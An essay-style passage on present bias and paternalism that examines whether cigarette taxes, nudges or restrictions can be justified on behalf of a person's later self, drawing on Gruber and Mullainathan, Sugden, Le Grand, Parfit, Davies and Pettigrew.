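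Ordinary impatience would not make Nora change her mind. Suppose she halved the value of everything for each day she had to wait. On Thursday, drinking at the party would be worth 0.5 × 6 − 0.25 × 10 = +0.5, and on Friday it would be worth 6 − 0.5 × 10 = +1, so she would plan to drink and then do so. Economists call this exponential discounting, and give an event *k* days away a weight of δᵏ. The present-bias model also multiplies every future weight by β, so the weights become 1, βδ, βδ² and so on. *Do Cigarette Taxes Make Smokers Happier?* (Gruber and Mullainathan, 2002) applies this model to smoking. Only the step from today to tomorrow includes the extra β, so a person's plans can change when a future day becomes today. In Nora's actual case, δ is 1.

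Some people know that they have this bias and others do not. Ted O'Donoghue and Matthew Rabin studied the naive case, in which a person expects to keep to her plans and is repeatedly wrong. Many young smokers seem to be naive in this way. Gruber and Mullainathan cite figures showing that 56 per cent of American smokers in their last year of high school said they would not be smoking five years later, but only 31 per cent had quit by then. Among those who smoked more than a pack a day, those who had expected to stop were about as likely to be smoking as those who had not expected to.

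### A tax equal to the ignored harm

To decide whether drinking is bad for Nora, economists usually use the long-run criterion. They drop β and add up what is left, which gives 6 − 10 = −4. *Dynamic Inconsistency in Food Choice* (Sadoff, Samek and Sprenger, 2020) reports that economists who use this criterion, including O'Donoghue and Rabin, justify it by treating short-run departures from long-run preferences as mistakes. Sadoff and colleagues call the practice "simply tradition".

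Anyone who uses the long-run criterion sides with Nora's Monday plan, even though dropping β may look neutral because it treats Friday and Saturday alike. Nora also treats the two days alike on Monday, when she halves both. Her Monday score is therefore always half the long-run score, so both scores always give the same answer about whether she should drink.

Economists can use this standard to work out a corrective tax. By the long-run criterion, Nora should drink only on nights when it is worth more than 10 to her, but she drinks whenever it is worth more than 5 because she ignores half of the hangover. A tax equal to the ignored half, (1 − β) × 10 = 5, corrects this. With the tax, Friday's party is worth 6 − 5 − 5 = −4, so she stays sober. At her sister's wedding, where drinking would be worth 12, she gets 12 − 5 − 5 = +2 and drinks, as she would have planned to. A tax of 2 would also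 keep her sober on Friday, but she would still drink on a night worth 8.

Jonathan Gruber and Botond Kőszegi apply this reasoning to cigarettes. In their model, each cigarette lowers the smoker's later well-being and also makes her crave the next one more. They put the harm to the smoker herself at more than $35 a pack, as Gruber and Mullainathan report, counting only the effect on how long she lives. They conclude that even very modest present bias justifies a tax of well over $1 a pack, on top of any tax for harm to other people. The simple formula shows why so little bias is enough. If the harm is $35 a pack and β is 0.97, the smoker ignores 0.03 × $35, or $1.05, of the harm from each pack.

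Gary Becker and Kevin Murphy's older model of rational addiction implies the opposite. It assumes that a smoker knows cigarettes are addictive and discounts the future consistently. If smoking less were better for her overall, she would already be doing it, so a tax can only make her worse off. Both theories predict that smokers buy fewer cigarettes when the price rises, so economists can't tell from sales figures whether the tax helps them.

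Even a present-biased person may not welcome the tax. Suppose Nora has a similar party every Friday and the tax starts tonight. She loses 1 tonight, because the tax keeps her from drinking, which would have been worth +1 to her. If she knows that she would otherwise drink again next week, staying sober then is worth 0.5 × 4 = 2 to her now, so she gains overall. If she is naive, she expects to stay sober next week anyway and sees the tax only as a loss.

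The tax also affects people who have no bias. Nora's friend Ravi counts tomorrow in full and drinks only on nights worth more than 10 to him. With a tax of 5, he doesn't drink on a night worth 12 and loses 2, even though he was making no mistake. A tax of 2 would stop him only on nights worth between 10 and 12, when he had little to gain from drinking. Small taxes are therefore easier to justify than large ones when officials cannot tell Nora from Ravi.

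### Counting only the choices that agree

Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel proposed a rule that counts both the Monday choice and the Friday choice. Under it, one option is better for a person than another only if she never chooses the other when both are available. On Monday Nora chooses to stay sober, and on Friday she chooses to drink, so by this rule neither option is better for her.

The rule does rank some of her options. If drinking is worth more than 10, she plans to drink and does, so drinking is better. If it is worth less than 5, she chooses to stay sober whenever we ask her, so staying sober is better. Between 5 and 10 her choices conflict, so the rule ranks neither option above the other. Those are exactly the nights when the tax of 5 changes what she does. Someone who accepts only Bernheim and Rangel's rule therefore cannot say whether keeping Nora sober on those nights is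 good or bad for her.

To decide which of Nora's choices counts, we have to exclude some of them as mistakes. That would be reasonable if, for example, the host had told her that the punch contained no alcohol. But she knew what she was drinking and how it would affect her on Saturday. An economist who excludes Friday's choice because it was present-biased is using the long-run criterion again. Another could exclude Monday's choice because Nora, sitting at her desk, had forgotten how much fun parties are, and would conclude that she should drink.

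### The fine Saturday

Sugden (2018), in *Paternalism and Entrepreneurship*, doubts that the earlier plan deserves any priority. He imagines a summer Friday after weeks of cold and rain. The forecast for Saturday is good, and he decides to spend the day on garden chores. The weather turns out just as he expected, but when he feels the sun he goes to the beach instead and eats crab sandwiches at a café. The café's owner had seen the same forecast, guessed that people would come on impulse, and bought extra crab.

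It would be strange to say that Sugden made a mistake by going to the beach, or that the café owner took advantage of his weakness. Yet his choices reversed just as Nora's did. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein's book *Nudge* divides a person into a far-sighted Planner and a short-sighted Doer, and Sugden takes them to be recommending that policymakers support the Planner. In one of their examples, a traveller at O'Hare Airport in Chicago sets out to buy fruit and yoghurt but gives in to the smell of cinnamon buns. Sugden thinks the bun seller does much the same as the café owner, since both cater to what people want when they buy.

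He argues that people have good reason to want such sellers. In a model he developed with Ben McQuillin, each person has one unit of wine and one unit of money, which stands for everything else, to consume over two periods. In the first period, the person cares much more about money and expects this to continue. In the second, the person cares much more about wine. Without traders, the person consumes half a unit of each in both periods. If traders foresee the change, they buy half a unit of wine from the person early and sell it back later at the same price. The person then consumes a quarter of a unit of wine in the first period, when he cares little about it, and three-quarters in the second, when he cares a lot.

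With the traders, his consumption in each period is better by his preferences at the time. But by his original preferences, the whole outcome is worse than it would have been without the traders. Sugden's formula for those preferences gives a score of about −0.84 with traders and −0.69 without them. So the trade benefits him only if we count his later taste for wine once he has it. Sugden counts it because he thinks of a person as continuing through time and identifying with each of her choices as she makes it.

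Critics of "sin taxes" on products such as alcohol and tobacco add that preferences need room to develop. Charles Delmotte and Malte Dold, quoted in the blog post *Behavioural economics and flawed paternalism* (2021), start from Mill's comparison of human nature to a tree that has to grow on all sides. On this view, people form their own preferences by trying different ways of living. Delmotte and Dold argue that because people cannot predict what they will come to want, they would agree to a tax code that favours neither their present preferences nor their future ones. This is a good reason not to tax whatever officials consider a waste of time, but a weaker reason not to tax cigarettes, because addiction makes it harder for a smoker to act on any new preference she develops.

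The post's author goes further and suggests that people who order fruit for next week are only describing an idealised version of themselves, and that they really want the chocolate they take when the week comes. He regards stated preferences as nearly worthless because people give up nothing by stating them. But someone who orders fruit is making a real choice if the fruit will actually come. The author is right that her choice may express the person she would like to be, but it is still hers. She may care more about being a person who eats fruit than about the chocolate.

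### Le Grand's reply

Julian Le Grand answers the charge of arbitrariness in *Future Imperfect*. He points out that health cannot be traded as wine can. Jane, an eighteen-year-old, cannot sell some of her health to a trader and buy it back at sixty-five. If she smokes, she cannot later buy the health she will want.

Le Grand assumes that most people want their lives as a whole to go as well as possible. A government agency can observe how much people enjoy smoking and how badly they suffer from the diseases it causes. If the suffering is clearly greater, Jane is failing to achieve her own aim by smoking. But she knows that smoking is dangerous, so the agency needs some reason to think it can judge better than she can. If she lacks facts, it should provide them and leave the decision to her. If she gives less weight to the future than the agency would, Le Grand sees no ground for calling her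 wrong. He accepts that the agency can judge better because a girl of eighteen can hardly imagine being seriously ill at sixty-five. This resembles the projection bias that makes hungry people order too much chocolate.

On this account, a person's later interests do not automatically override her present ones. If stopping Jane would harm her more now than it would help her later, the agency should leave her alone. It might even put present interests ahead of future ones, for instance by limiting the working hours of people who are ruining their health for the sake of their careers.

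Le Grand's standard is to favour whichever of the Planner and the Doer has the better grasp of what each option will be like, and it also handles Sugden's Saturday well. After weeks of rain, Sugden probably could not imagine on Friday how good the sun would feel, so his Planner misjudged. In Jane's case, the Doer misjudges. The standard is a principled way to choose between them and does not always favour the same one, so it answers the charge of arbitrariness better than the long-run criterion does.

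But it does not justify the tax on Nora, who has had plenty of hangovers and knows what Saturday will be like. Le Grand says he is unsure whether inconsistent discounting alone can justify intervention. His premise that people want their lives to go as well as possible overall seems to imply that it can, since drinking leaves Nora with 6 − 10 = −4 over the two days. He could reply that caring more about tonight is simply one of her preferences, but then he would be giving up that premise. The long-run criterion is not arbitrary for people who want the best life overall, but Sugden's objection still applies to everyone else.

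Le Grand has another reply for readers who dislike officials imposing their judgement. We could treat the present and future Jane as two people and ask what they would agree to, with the government representing the future Jane. The present Jane would want something in return for accepting a tax, such as a payment for not smoking that her older self repays through taxes.

Such a deal is possible in Nora's case. Drinking on Friday is worth +1 to her. If the government pays her *p* to stay sober and takes it back on Saturday, the deal is worth *p* − 0.5*p* to her on Friday, so she will accept any *p* above 2. On Saturday she is better off as long as *p* is below 10, because she has avoided a hangover worth −10 to her. The corrective tax, by contrast, leaves her worse off on Friday night without compensating her. But everyone at the party would claim the payment, including people who never drink.

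### Groceries ordered a week ahead

These arguments assume that people's choices do reverse and that the reversals are not just noise. Sadoff and colleagues tested this with 389 customers of two grocery stores in poor neighbourhoods of Chicago and Los Angeles. The customers signed up for free home deliveries and did not know they were in an experiment. Each chose $10 worth of food for delivery about a week later from a list of ten fruits and vegetables and ten sweet or salty snacks. When the delivery came, the driver unexpectedly offered to exchange up to four items for others from the same list.

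Forty-six per cent of the customers exchanged at least one item. Their final baskets had significantly fewer fruits and vegetables and more calories, mostly from fat. Random changes of mind would not consistently favour snacks. In Chicago all the fruit and vegetables were perishable and none of the snacks were, so some people might have been getting rid of bruised fruit. But the researchers used mostly perishable foods of both kinds in Los Angeles and found the same pattern. However, Zeidler (2024), in *Present Bias in Choices over Food and Money*, analysed 3,666 lunch choices at a college canteen and found no reversals in how healthy the meals were as a whole.

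Before a later delivery, Sadoff and colleagues asked customers whether they wanted the chance to make exchanges again or preferred to commit to their orders. Fifty-three per cent chose to commit, but only 44 per cent of those who had made exchanges the first time did so, compared with 60 per cent of those who had not. The people with the most to gain from commitment were therefore less likely to choose it. Zeidler also found that diners who showed self-control took up a commitment device, while those who declined it were present-biased.

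This could mean that many present-biased people are naive. It could also mean that they like being able to change their minds, as Sugden does on a sunny Saturday. Someone who swaps carrots for crisps and then asks for the same chance next week may be glad she swapped. Even a request for commitment is not perfect evidence that a person endorses her plan. Carrera, Royer and colleagues ran an experiment on gym attendance with 1,248 people and found that errors in valuing commitment contracts influenced who took them up (*Who Chooses Commitment?*).

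Sadoff and colleagues then compared several ways of measuring welfare. They estimated how much people valued different features of food when ordering and when the driver was at the door, and used each set of values to score the baskets. Whether the exchanges raised welfare depended almost entirely on which choices they counted. For the typical customer who made exchanges, welfare fell by about 5 per cent when measured by the values at ordering and rose by about as much when measured by the values at the door.

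Sadoff and colleagues tried to decide between the conflicting choices with a measure based only on foods that a customer never exchanged. This borrows Bernheim and Rangel's idea of relying on choices that agree, but extends it to choices that conflict. If a woman ordered an apple and then swapped it for crisps, Bernheim and Rangel's rule would not rank one above the other. Sadoff and colleagues use the foods she never exchanged to estimate how much she values fruit in general, and then apply that value to the apple. By this measure, half of the customers who made exchanges were worse off for it. But that value may not hold for the apple, because she may value fruit when choosing between a banana and a pear but not when someone is offering her crisps.

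The researchers also estimated the effects of different policies. Some people are worse off keeping to their orders, even by the values they had when ordering, because the scores depend on the food's features and an exchange can happen to improve a basket.

| Policy | Customers affected | Worse off by values when ordering | Worse off by values at delivery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offer everyone the option to commit | about 20% | 5.9% | 11.2% |
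| Make everyone keep to their order | about 45% | about 15% | about 30% |
| Hold only selected customers to their order | about 20% | 0.2% | 7% |

The last policy applies to customers whose exchanges made them worse off on the measure based on steady choices. It harms very few people on any of the measures, but a store would need to know each customer's habits very well, and would have to tell some customers that they can't have crisps even though their neighbours can. We also can't conclude from the figures that the exchanges were mistakes. Every measure is based on choices, so a defender of the Doer can still say that only the choices people made with the food in front of them matter.

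### Whether taxed smokers are happier

Gruber and Mullainathan tried to avoid this problem by looking at how happy people said they were. If cigarette taxes help smokers control themselves, smokers should be happier when taxes rise, but if Becker and Murphy are right, smokers should be less happy, at least at first. The researchers used surveys of about 36,000 Americans from 1973 to 1998 and about 100,000 Canadians from 1985 to 1998. States and provinces changed their cigarette taxes at different times during those years.

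Because a tax rise changes who smokes, they used facts such as age, education and income to estimate how likely each person was to smoke, rather than simply comparing smokers with non-smokers. They then checked whether likely smokers became happier relative to unlikely smokers when taxes rose. Anything that affected everyone in a state equally, such as a good year for the local economy, would cancel out.

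In the United States, each extra cent of tax reduced the chance of being unhappy by 0.156 percentage points for someone with a predicted 100 per cent chance of smoking, relative to someone with a predicted zero chance. In Canada the reduction was 0.048 points. If one American had a 60 per cent chance of smoking and another had a 20 per cent chance, a ten-cent rise would reduce the first person's chance of being unhappy by about 0.6 points relative to the second's.

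Even so, the American effect is suspiciously large. It implies that a 50-cent cigarette tax would reduce a smoker's unhappiness as much as moving from the bottom quarter of incomes to the top quarter. Gruber and Mullainathan looked for other explanations and found that taxes on beer, petrol and general sales did not have the same effect, so the benefit probably did not come from how governments spent the money.

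A harder problem is that Becker and Murphy's rational smoker might also be happier in the long run. When the tax rises, she could suffer through withdrawal and feel better afterwards, but still judge that the change was not worth it. Gruber and Mullainathan therefore looked at changes between one Canadian survey and the next. When taxes rose, unhappiness fell among the people most likely to smoke and did not clearly change among those least likely to. But the surveys were at least a year apart, which is long enough to get over the worst of quitting. The later journal version, *Do Cigarette Taxes Make Smokers Happier*, concludes only that the effects of these taxes on welfare are more complicated than simple rational models suggest.

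Later studies reach different conclusions about whether tobacco taxes make smokers better off. Frontier Economics' *New research finds evidence that tobacco tax increases can improve smokers’ well-being* describes a 2016 British study which found that tax rises had improved smokers' well-being. One of the study's authors worked for Frontier Economics. But Odermatt and Stutzer (2015) studied 40 European countries and regions between 1990 and 2011, and found that higher cigarette prices made likely smokers less satisfied with their lives. Smoking bans had little effect on life satisfaction overall, but raised it among smokers who wanted to quit. That last result fits Goodin's condition that a person should prefer to have the preference she acts on, since the smokers who benefited would rather not smoke.

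Even if every study had found that taxes make smokers happier, Sugden could object that happiness surveys measure neither a smoker's plan to quit nor her wish for a cigarette. That is the only reason economists who use the surveys don't have to choose between the two. A man may prefer evenings spent smoking with his brother to the slightly better mood he would be in without them. If a tax ends those evenings, he may report being happier and still be worse off on the preference view of welfare.

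## Whether a later self has authority over the present one

A perfect measure of how smoking affects a person's whole life would still not show that anyone may stop her from smoking. Even if her interests at forty matter to how well her life goes, the claim that someone else may enforce them against her choice at seventeen needs a separate argument.

The difference between having a reason to oppose someone's choice and having the authority to override it is easier to see in a case without addiction or a minor. Howard is fifty-five and spends his savings on a boat, knowing he will be short of money at seventy-five. Suppose the hardship will harm him more than the boat benefits him. His later hardship gives him a reason to keep the money and gives his sister a reason to argue with him. She can also refuse to pay for the mooring, but she has no authority to secretly move his savings into a pension,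 even if her calculations are right.

People often treat the two claims as one because they assume that the dispute is about knowledge. Liberals ask how a paternalist could know better than the person herself what is good for her. According to the blog post *Paternalism can be kind, just not to present-you*, a paternalist doesn't have to. A young woman may smoke because she gives only half weight to the harm it will do her at sixty, as Nora does with her hangovers. Someone who agrees with her about every fact but gives the later harm full weight may want to stop her. The post asks why she should be free to hurt a woman of sixty just because the two "happen to pass through the same body". That is a fair question, but it combines the question of whether she is wrong to give the harm half weight with the question of whether her being wrong would entitle anyone to overrule her.

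### Equal concern for every part of a life

Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, quotes the Victorian utilitarian Henry Sidgwick's view that the common idea of rationality includes "equal and impartial concern for all parts of one's conscious life". Philosophers call this temporal neutrality. On this view, the timing of a benefit is not in itself a reason to count it less. A person may discount a holiday ten years away because it might never happen, but not merely because it is ten years away. Similarly, someone who puts off a painful operation, knowing that the delay will make it more painful, is making a mistake. After Sidgwick, Thomas Nagel defended a similar view on the ground that a person is equally real at every time in her life.

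Under neutrality, the later self has no greater claim than the present one. If the woman of forty has a claim because she is as real as the girl, then the girl, who would have to go without, has the same claim. Her evenings with her friends count as much as any evenings at forty. Neutrality also does not settle whether Ann should judge a marriage by what she wants now or by what she would want as a wife.

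Sidgwick's principle concerns what a person should care about in her own life. Howard may be irrational to buy the boat, but as Parfit observes, we don't believe we have a general right to prevent people from acting irrationally.

### The boy and the old man he will become

Parfit tries to supply the missing right by changing how we think of the later self. He denies that any further fact, such as a soul, makes a boy and an old man the same person. He thinks they are linked only by physical continuity and a web of memories, intentions and character traits. He calls the direct links in this web psychological connectedness. These links can be strong or weak, and they are part of what gives a person reason to care about his own future.

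Suppose a man will have one day of pain tomorrow and another in forty years. His psychological links to himself tomorrow are much stronger than his links to himself in forty years. For Parfit, these links are one of the man's two reasons to care about his future pain, and the other is continuity, which consists of overlapping chains of such links. Parfit concludes that it can't be irrational for the man to care less about the later pain, because the first reason is weaker. This discount depends on how much the links weaken rather than on time itself, so it makes little difference over a month, or even a year.

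One objection to Parfit's view is that, in an ordinary life, the psychological links between a person's present and later selves never weaken enough to justify caring less about the later self. Parfit admits that he once answered this with a circular argument. He instead points to friendship, indebtedness and other relations that people reasonably treat as less important when they are weaker. The comparison makes his view plausible, though someone who remembers almost nothing of her teens may still expect any pain at seventy to be fully hers.

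If a boy takes up smoking knowing that it may kill him painfully in fifty years, and hardly cares, we can't always call him irrational. But Parfit thinks the act is worse than unwise and proposes calling it morally wrong. One reason is that it increases the total amount of suffering, and the fact that the boy himself will suffer doesn't excuse it. Another is that a person may have special obligations to his future self, as parents have to their children. The boy feels about the old man he will become roughly as he feels about his friends' elderly parents. Parfit also compares future selves to future generations, because they too "have no vote".

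Most people think it permissible to prevent serious wrongdoing, even by force. If great imprudence is seriously wrong, they should think it permissible to prevent that too. Parfit accepts this paternalist conclusion, and holds that autonomy does not include a right to do oneself great harm for no good reason. He adds that two familiar objections to paternalism remain as strong as before: it is better for people to learn from their own mistakes, and it is harder for others to know that these are mistakes.

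The American legal scholar Donald Regan had made a similar argument from identity to paternalism. If the man of fifty is different enough from the boy to count as someone else, then stopping the boy prevents harm to another person, which even Mill allowed. But when he introduced a revised version of his essay in *Paternalism, Freedom, Identity, and Commitment*, Regan (1983) wrote that he had reached no general conclusions in which he had much confidence.

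Parfit had reason to be cautious. As with the boy who wants a tattoo, protecting a later self is not paternalism if that self is somebody else, and the rule against harming others does not apply if he is the same person. Parfit warns against taking talk of successive selves too literally, and compares it to dividing English history into Anglo-Saxon, medieval and Tudor England. He could answer that the relation between earlier and later selves comes in degrees, so the harm is partly to oneself and partly like harm to somebody else. But then the case for coercion grows stronger as the relation weakens, which usually happens as the harm gets further into the future and becomes harder for outsiders to predict.

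Treating later selves as other people would also justify less than it seems to. The law may forbid Howard to poison a stranger, but few people think it may make him give most of his savings to one particular stranger. Smoking is more like the poisoning, since it damages the old man's lungs, while buying the boat is more like declining to make a gift. Regan's argument therefore supports restrictions on tobacco better than compulsory pensions, unless we add that people owe their later selves something like what parents owe their children.

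A critic at the Cato Institute, an American libertarian think tank, objects that a smoker has more than one future self. His self a year from now would probably prefer that he had enjoyed the year. The self who regrets smoking at sixty may never exist, because the smoker may die of something else first. This counts against speaking of "the later self" as though only one had an interest in the decision. It is not a strong objection to preventing a serious risk, since we also stop people from exposing others to serious risks.

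The step from wrongdoing to coercion is weaker still. In *Nudging for changing selves*, Pettigrew (2023) agrees that criticism of people who don't save often sounds moral, as if they were being selfish towards their older selves. But he points out that governments leave many kinds of wrongdoing alone. For example, nobody proposes official measures to steer people away from cheating on their lovers or lying to their friends. Parfit would have to explain why the state should intervene when people wrong their future selves but not in these other cases.

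### When a person's ends will change

In *Paternalism and evaluative shift*, Davies (2017) tries to justify overriding a person's current ends without calling them mistaken or treating her later self as somebody else. His main example is a person who cares far more about her youth than about her old age. She saves nothing and ignores any damage to her health that won't trouble her until later. She may even foresee the consequences. At seventy she rejects the outlook that led her to live this way. Davies calls this an evaluative shift and distinguishes it from ordinary regret, since someone who loses a sensible bet can regret the loss and still think she was right to bet.

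Davies argues that an expected shift in a person's values weakens three common objections to paternalism. First, it is usually arrogant to tell a woman what she values, because she knows her own mind best. But she has no special access to what she will value at seventy, and people who have watched many others grow old may predict it better. Second, it is usually good for her to live by her own values, but if we leave her alone she will do so only while she is young, and by seventy she may be too poor and ill to live that way. Third, interference usually implies that her judgement is defective, but here we can say that she makes two judgements at different times and that both deserve respect. He adds that we have some reason to prevent serious suffering when the sufferer can't prevent it herself, as when a woman of seventy can't go back and save money.

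Davies does not give the later self final authority over the present one. A reviewer asked him about a person who wanted an intervention in advance but opposes it when the time comes. Davies agrees that nobody should intervene, because all the costs and benefits fall on her as she is at that point. When they fall on both selves, he would weigh them against each other. He thinks stopping somebody from getting a tattoo would go too far. As a plausible minimum, he suggests intervening when there is a considerable risk that a person will both change her outlook and fall below a sufficient standard of living.

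This avoids the problem with Regan's argument, because the woman can be the same person at thirty and at seventy. But we still need a reason to restrict her at thirty when we could help her at seventy, which would respect both of her outlooks. Davies answers that helping her later may cost everyone else much more, and that they may choose the cheaper of two permissible options. They may well have that right, but then they are restricting her partly to save themselves money and not simply for her own good.

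Davies's case also shows less about authority than about interests. If neither of her judgements automatically takes priority, that does not mean a third party should decide between them. She can already decide for herself, and an opponent of paternalism can say that the decision should be hers.

### Settling one's own life

On this view, some questions are a person's own to settle, whether or not she settles them well. There may be no correct answer for the new father who turns down a promotion to be at home. He has to decide what sort of year he wants, and he has the right to decide even if he isn't the best judge of how he will feel about it later. This is also why we can wrong a person while benefiting her. If Howard's sister secretly moved his money, she would wrong him even if he thanked her at seventy-five.

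If the father needed his later self's approval, that self would need approval from a still later one. The man of fifty would have to answer to the man of seventy, who would have to answer to the man of eighty. Either nobody has authority over his own life until he is dying, or each self has it in turn. The second view is much more believable, and it means the father decides now and is free to change his mind next year.

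If successive selves take turns deciding, an earlier self can use up options that later ones need. A woman who is irreversibly sterilised at eighteen cannot decide at thirty-five whether to bear children. But if people could never close off later options, they could not have a child or give up a job to take another abroad. Most later selves inherit decisions they would not have made and can still decide plenty for themselves. The right to settle one's life is much weaker when a choice would leave the later self too ill or too poor to decide much, and Davies would confine most interference to such cases.

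### Being glad afterwards

A natural way to reconcile the two sides is to ask whether the person will later be grateful for the interference. Gerald Dworkin described a parent's restrictions as a wager that the child will later recognise their wisdom. For example, a girl whose parents keep her from smoking will probably be grateful by the time she is thirty. This view is attractive because it makes the parent answer to the child's own eventual judgement.

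Correctly predicting that someone will consent is not the same as having their consent. A man who takes his neighbour's car without asking may be sure that she will forgive him, but he does not have her permission. Later consent isn't necessary for justified interference either. The Victorian Web's *Weak Paternalism* returns to Mill's man on the unsafe bridge and imagines that he condemns the people who held him back. Their interference was still not wrong, because they acted in response to a defect in his choice. People often come to appreciate interference with their impaired choices, so gratitude can be a sign that a choice was impaired. In the same discussion, the ban on duelling gave an honourable excuse not to fight to men who had accepted challenges only because they feared being called cowards. Presumably many of them would have welcomed the ban at the time, if asked in private.

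Asking people only afterwards also makes sacrifices look better than they are. Suppose the government presses a worker to raise his pension contribution from £140 a month to £200. At sixty-seven he has the money and the years of going without are over, so he is pleased. He might have been just as pleased if he had been pressed to contribute £400. Pettigrew notes that if the retired man's approval were enough, officials could push people into any sacrifice that benefited their future selves.

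A more serious problem is that an intervention can cause the person to approve of it. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein defend nudges, which change how officials present a choice but leave every option open. They count a nudge as legitimate if the people affected, when fully informed and thinking clearly, would judge themselves better off afterwards. L. A. Paul and Sunstein later saw a difficulty with this test, and Pettigrew illustrates it with the decision to adopt a child. Daniel prefers to remain childless. The government nudges him into adopting, he comes to love the child, and he is sincerely glad of the nudge. The nudge therefore passes the test, even though officials steered him towards a life he did not want, which changed what he wanted.

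Elizabeth Harman examined the same reasoning when a person applies it to herself. "I'll be glad I did it" may be a good enough reason to get off the sofa and go for a run. Pettigrew gives a version of one of her examples in which it is a terrible reason. Deborah wants a baby and has a virus that will clear up in three months. If she conceives now, her child will very probably develop an aggressive cancer at around forty. If she waits, she will have a different child, who will not face this risk. If she doesn't wait, she will love the child she has, prefer having had him to having had any other, and be glad she didn't wait. Even so, she clearly should wait.

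It would make sense for her to be glad later, because she would love a particular child, but that child does not yet exist for her to love. She would also be glad if she waited to have a child, so expecting to be glad doesn't help her choose. The runner's case is different because she already wants to be fit and can see, before she gets off the sofa, that the run will help.

In *Internal and External Paternalism*, Ben-Moshe distinguishes interventions based on a standard the person could come to recognise by deliberating from those based on a standard he could come to recognise only through some nonrational conversion. One of his examples is a rider whose accident has left him paralysed and dependent on a ventilator, and who asks his doctors to disconnect it. The rider might also say that he badly wants to see his son get married next year. A doctor who urged him to live until the wedding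 would be appealing to something he already values. If she told him only that paralysed people often acquire new values and become content, she would be asking him to defer to a future self whose outlook he may not share. That future contentment would still be relevant to his welfare, but it would have much less authority over his present choice.

### Asking before and after

We could stop officials from manufacturing approval by requiring that a person approve of a nudge both before and after it. The nudge towards adoption would fail this test, because Daniel does not want a child beforehand. Pettigrew thinks this requirement is nearly right, but the case of a second man, Simon, shows a problem with it. Simon slightly prefers to be a father. If he adopted, he would value his whole life much less, though he would still rather have the child than not. These are Pettigrew's numbers for the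 two cases.

| | Childless life | Life as a parent |
|---|---|---|
| Daniel now | 12 | 8 |
| Daniel after adopting | 4 | 128 |
| Simon now | 120 | 128 |
| Simon after adopting | 8 | 12 |

Each man's ratings stay as they are now if he does not adopt. Simon prefers fatherhood both before and after adopting, so a nudge would pass. But he would exchange a life he rates at 120 throughout for one he would come to rate at 12.

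Pettigrew therefore replaces a person's ratings at one moment with a weighted average of the ratings given by that person's selves at different times, as he recommends for decisions in general. A nudge is legitimate only if these averages favour it both before and after the nudge. If Simon's present self gets three-quarters of the weight and his later self gets one quarter, fatherhood scores 0.75 × 128 + 0.25 × 12 = 99. Childlessness scores 120, so the nudge rightly fails the test.

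With the same weights, fatherhood scores 0.75 × 8 + 0.25 × 128 = 38 for Daniel, against 12 for childlessness. After adopting, he would give most weight to his new outlook and favour fatherhood even more strongly. Pettigrew concludes that the government may nudge him, although the same nudge seemed objectionable under Thaler and Sunstein's test. Pettigrew can say that officials are now following Daniel's own weighing of his present and future selves, not just a preference they created.

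This result depends mostly on the figure of 128, however. With that figure, childlessness would score higher only if Daniel gave his present self more than 29/30 of the weight. If he would rate fatherhood at 20 instead, it would score 11 and the nudge would fail. Officials would therefore need to know how much he would love a child he has never met, on the same scale as his present ratings, and how much weight he gives to the father he might become.

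Daniel may never have decided on those weights. If so, Pettigrew would require strong evidence that Daniel would set them to favour the nudge. Without that condition, officials could help to choose his ends for him. Autonomy does not clearly rule this out, because on one influential account a person's ends are his own if he endorses them after reflecting on how he acquired them, and Daniel might do so as a father. Pettigrew objects instead that the government would have too much power over what its citizens want, as it would if it put party propaganda in schools. Pettigrew also thinks that officials should nearly always use the person's own view of what is rational, including how far he may discount the future. He admits that the knowledge his test requires is hard to get.

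Even if officials knew this, it is not clear why they should act on it. If Daniel's own weighing favours adopting, they can tell him what parents say and let him weigh it himself. The test also applies only to nudges, which leave him free to refuse, so passing it would not justify forcing him to do anything.

### Three choices

Interference is easiest to justify in the case of the girl who wants to smoke at seventeen. She will probably care much more about her health at forty whether or not anyone stops her now. Her parents, unlike the government in Daniel's case, would not be creating the outlook by which they hope to be judged. If they do nothing, she may well be ill at forty, wish they had acted, and be unable to undo the damage. If she becomes addicted, she may not be free to change her mind even at twenty. None of this depends on treating her later self as another person, and her age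 weakens her claim to decide for herself.

Suppose that Maria, who is thirty-two, wants to join a strict religious order, and her brother thinks she will regret it. If she joins, daily life in the order will probably teach her to value it. If he keeps her out, she may lose her faith and be grateful to him. Because either life could lead her to approve of it, her later contentment would not show that it was the life she should have chosen. Her brother has no authority to stop her, even if he is right that she would be happier outside.

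It matters how much of her choice Maria can reverse. If the order lets her leave, she can act on a later change of mind, though she can't get back her thirties or the chance to have children in them. If she gives the order all her property and nobody outside would employ her at fifty, she comes closer to Davies's minimum for interference. But the law could protect the later Maria without overruling the present one, by making sure that anyone who leaves has enough to live on. If the order deceived her or pressured her to join, she would not have settled the question for herself.

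Daniel's case is the weakest of the three, even though he might gain the most. His preferences would change, and he would be grateful for the intervention, only if he had a child. If everyone leaves him alone, he will go on preferring his life as it is, and he will not end up worse off by his own standards or wish that somebody had intervened. Adopting is also about as irreversible as a choice can be, and a mistake would harm a child as well as Daniel. His friends can reasonably tell him that many reluctant parents are glad they did it. If he thinks it over and still says no, the happiness he might have had as a father does not give anyone the right to insist.

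Some people who don't want children will never have any and then change their minds at fifty. Their later selves would have something to regret, and a friend who foresaw this would have a stronger reason to speak up. But even well-founded regret at fifty would not give the friend, or anyone else, authority over whether they become parents at thirty-five.

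## Waiting periods, self-binding and advance directives

A person can sometimes decide for herself which of her preferences should count, even if nobody else may decide for her. A waiting period delays something she might want only briefly, so that she can find out whether she still wants it. Self-binding lets her restrict her later choices, and relies on her knowing her own weak moments. An advance directive records how she wants others to treat her if she becomes unable to decide, and relies on her judgement being better now than it will be then.

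### Waiting to see

If the law made the tattooist wait a week, nobody would have to guess whether the boy's wish was a passing one, because they could see whether he came back. The official who wrote the rule would need to know only that a fair number of customers change their minds within a week.

Waiting periods protect people from passing moods much better than from lasting changes in what they want, because a delay screens out only the wishes that fade before it ends. The boy may still want the tattoo on Saturday and hate it at forty, and no tolerable delay would prevent that.

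Waiting periods also burden everyone whose wish is settled. Suppose that 20 of every 100 customers would drop the idea within a week, and that each avoids 50 units of regret. If the wait burdens each of the other 80 by only 2 units, it prevents 1,000 units of regret and imposes 160 units of burden, a net benefit of 840. A three-month wait might lead 25 customers to drop the idea but burden each of the remaining 75 by as much as 15 units. It would prevent more mistakes than the one-week wait, but its net benefit would be only 125 units (1,250 minus 1,125).

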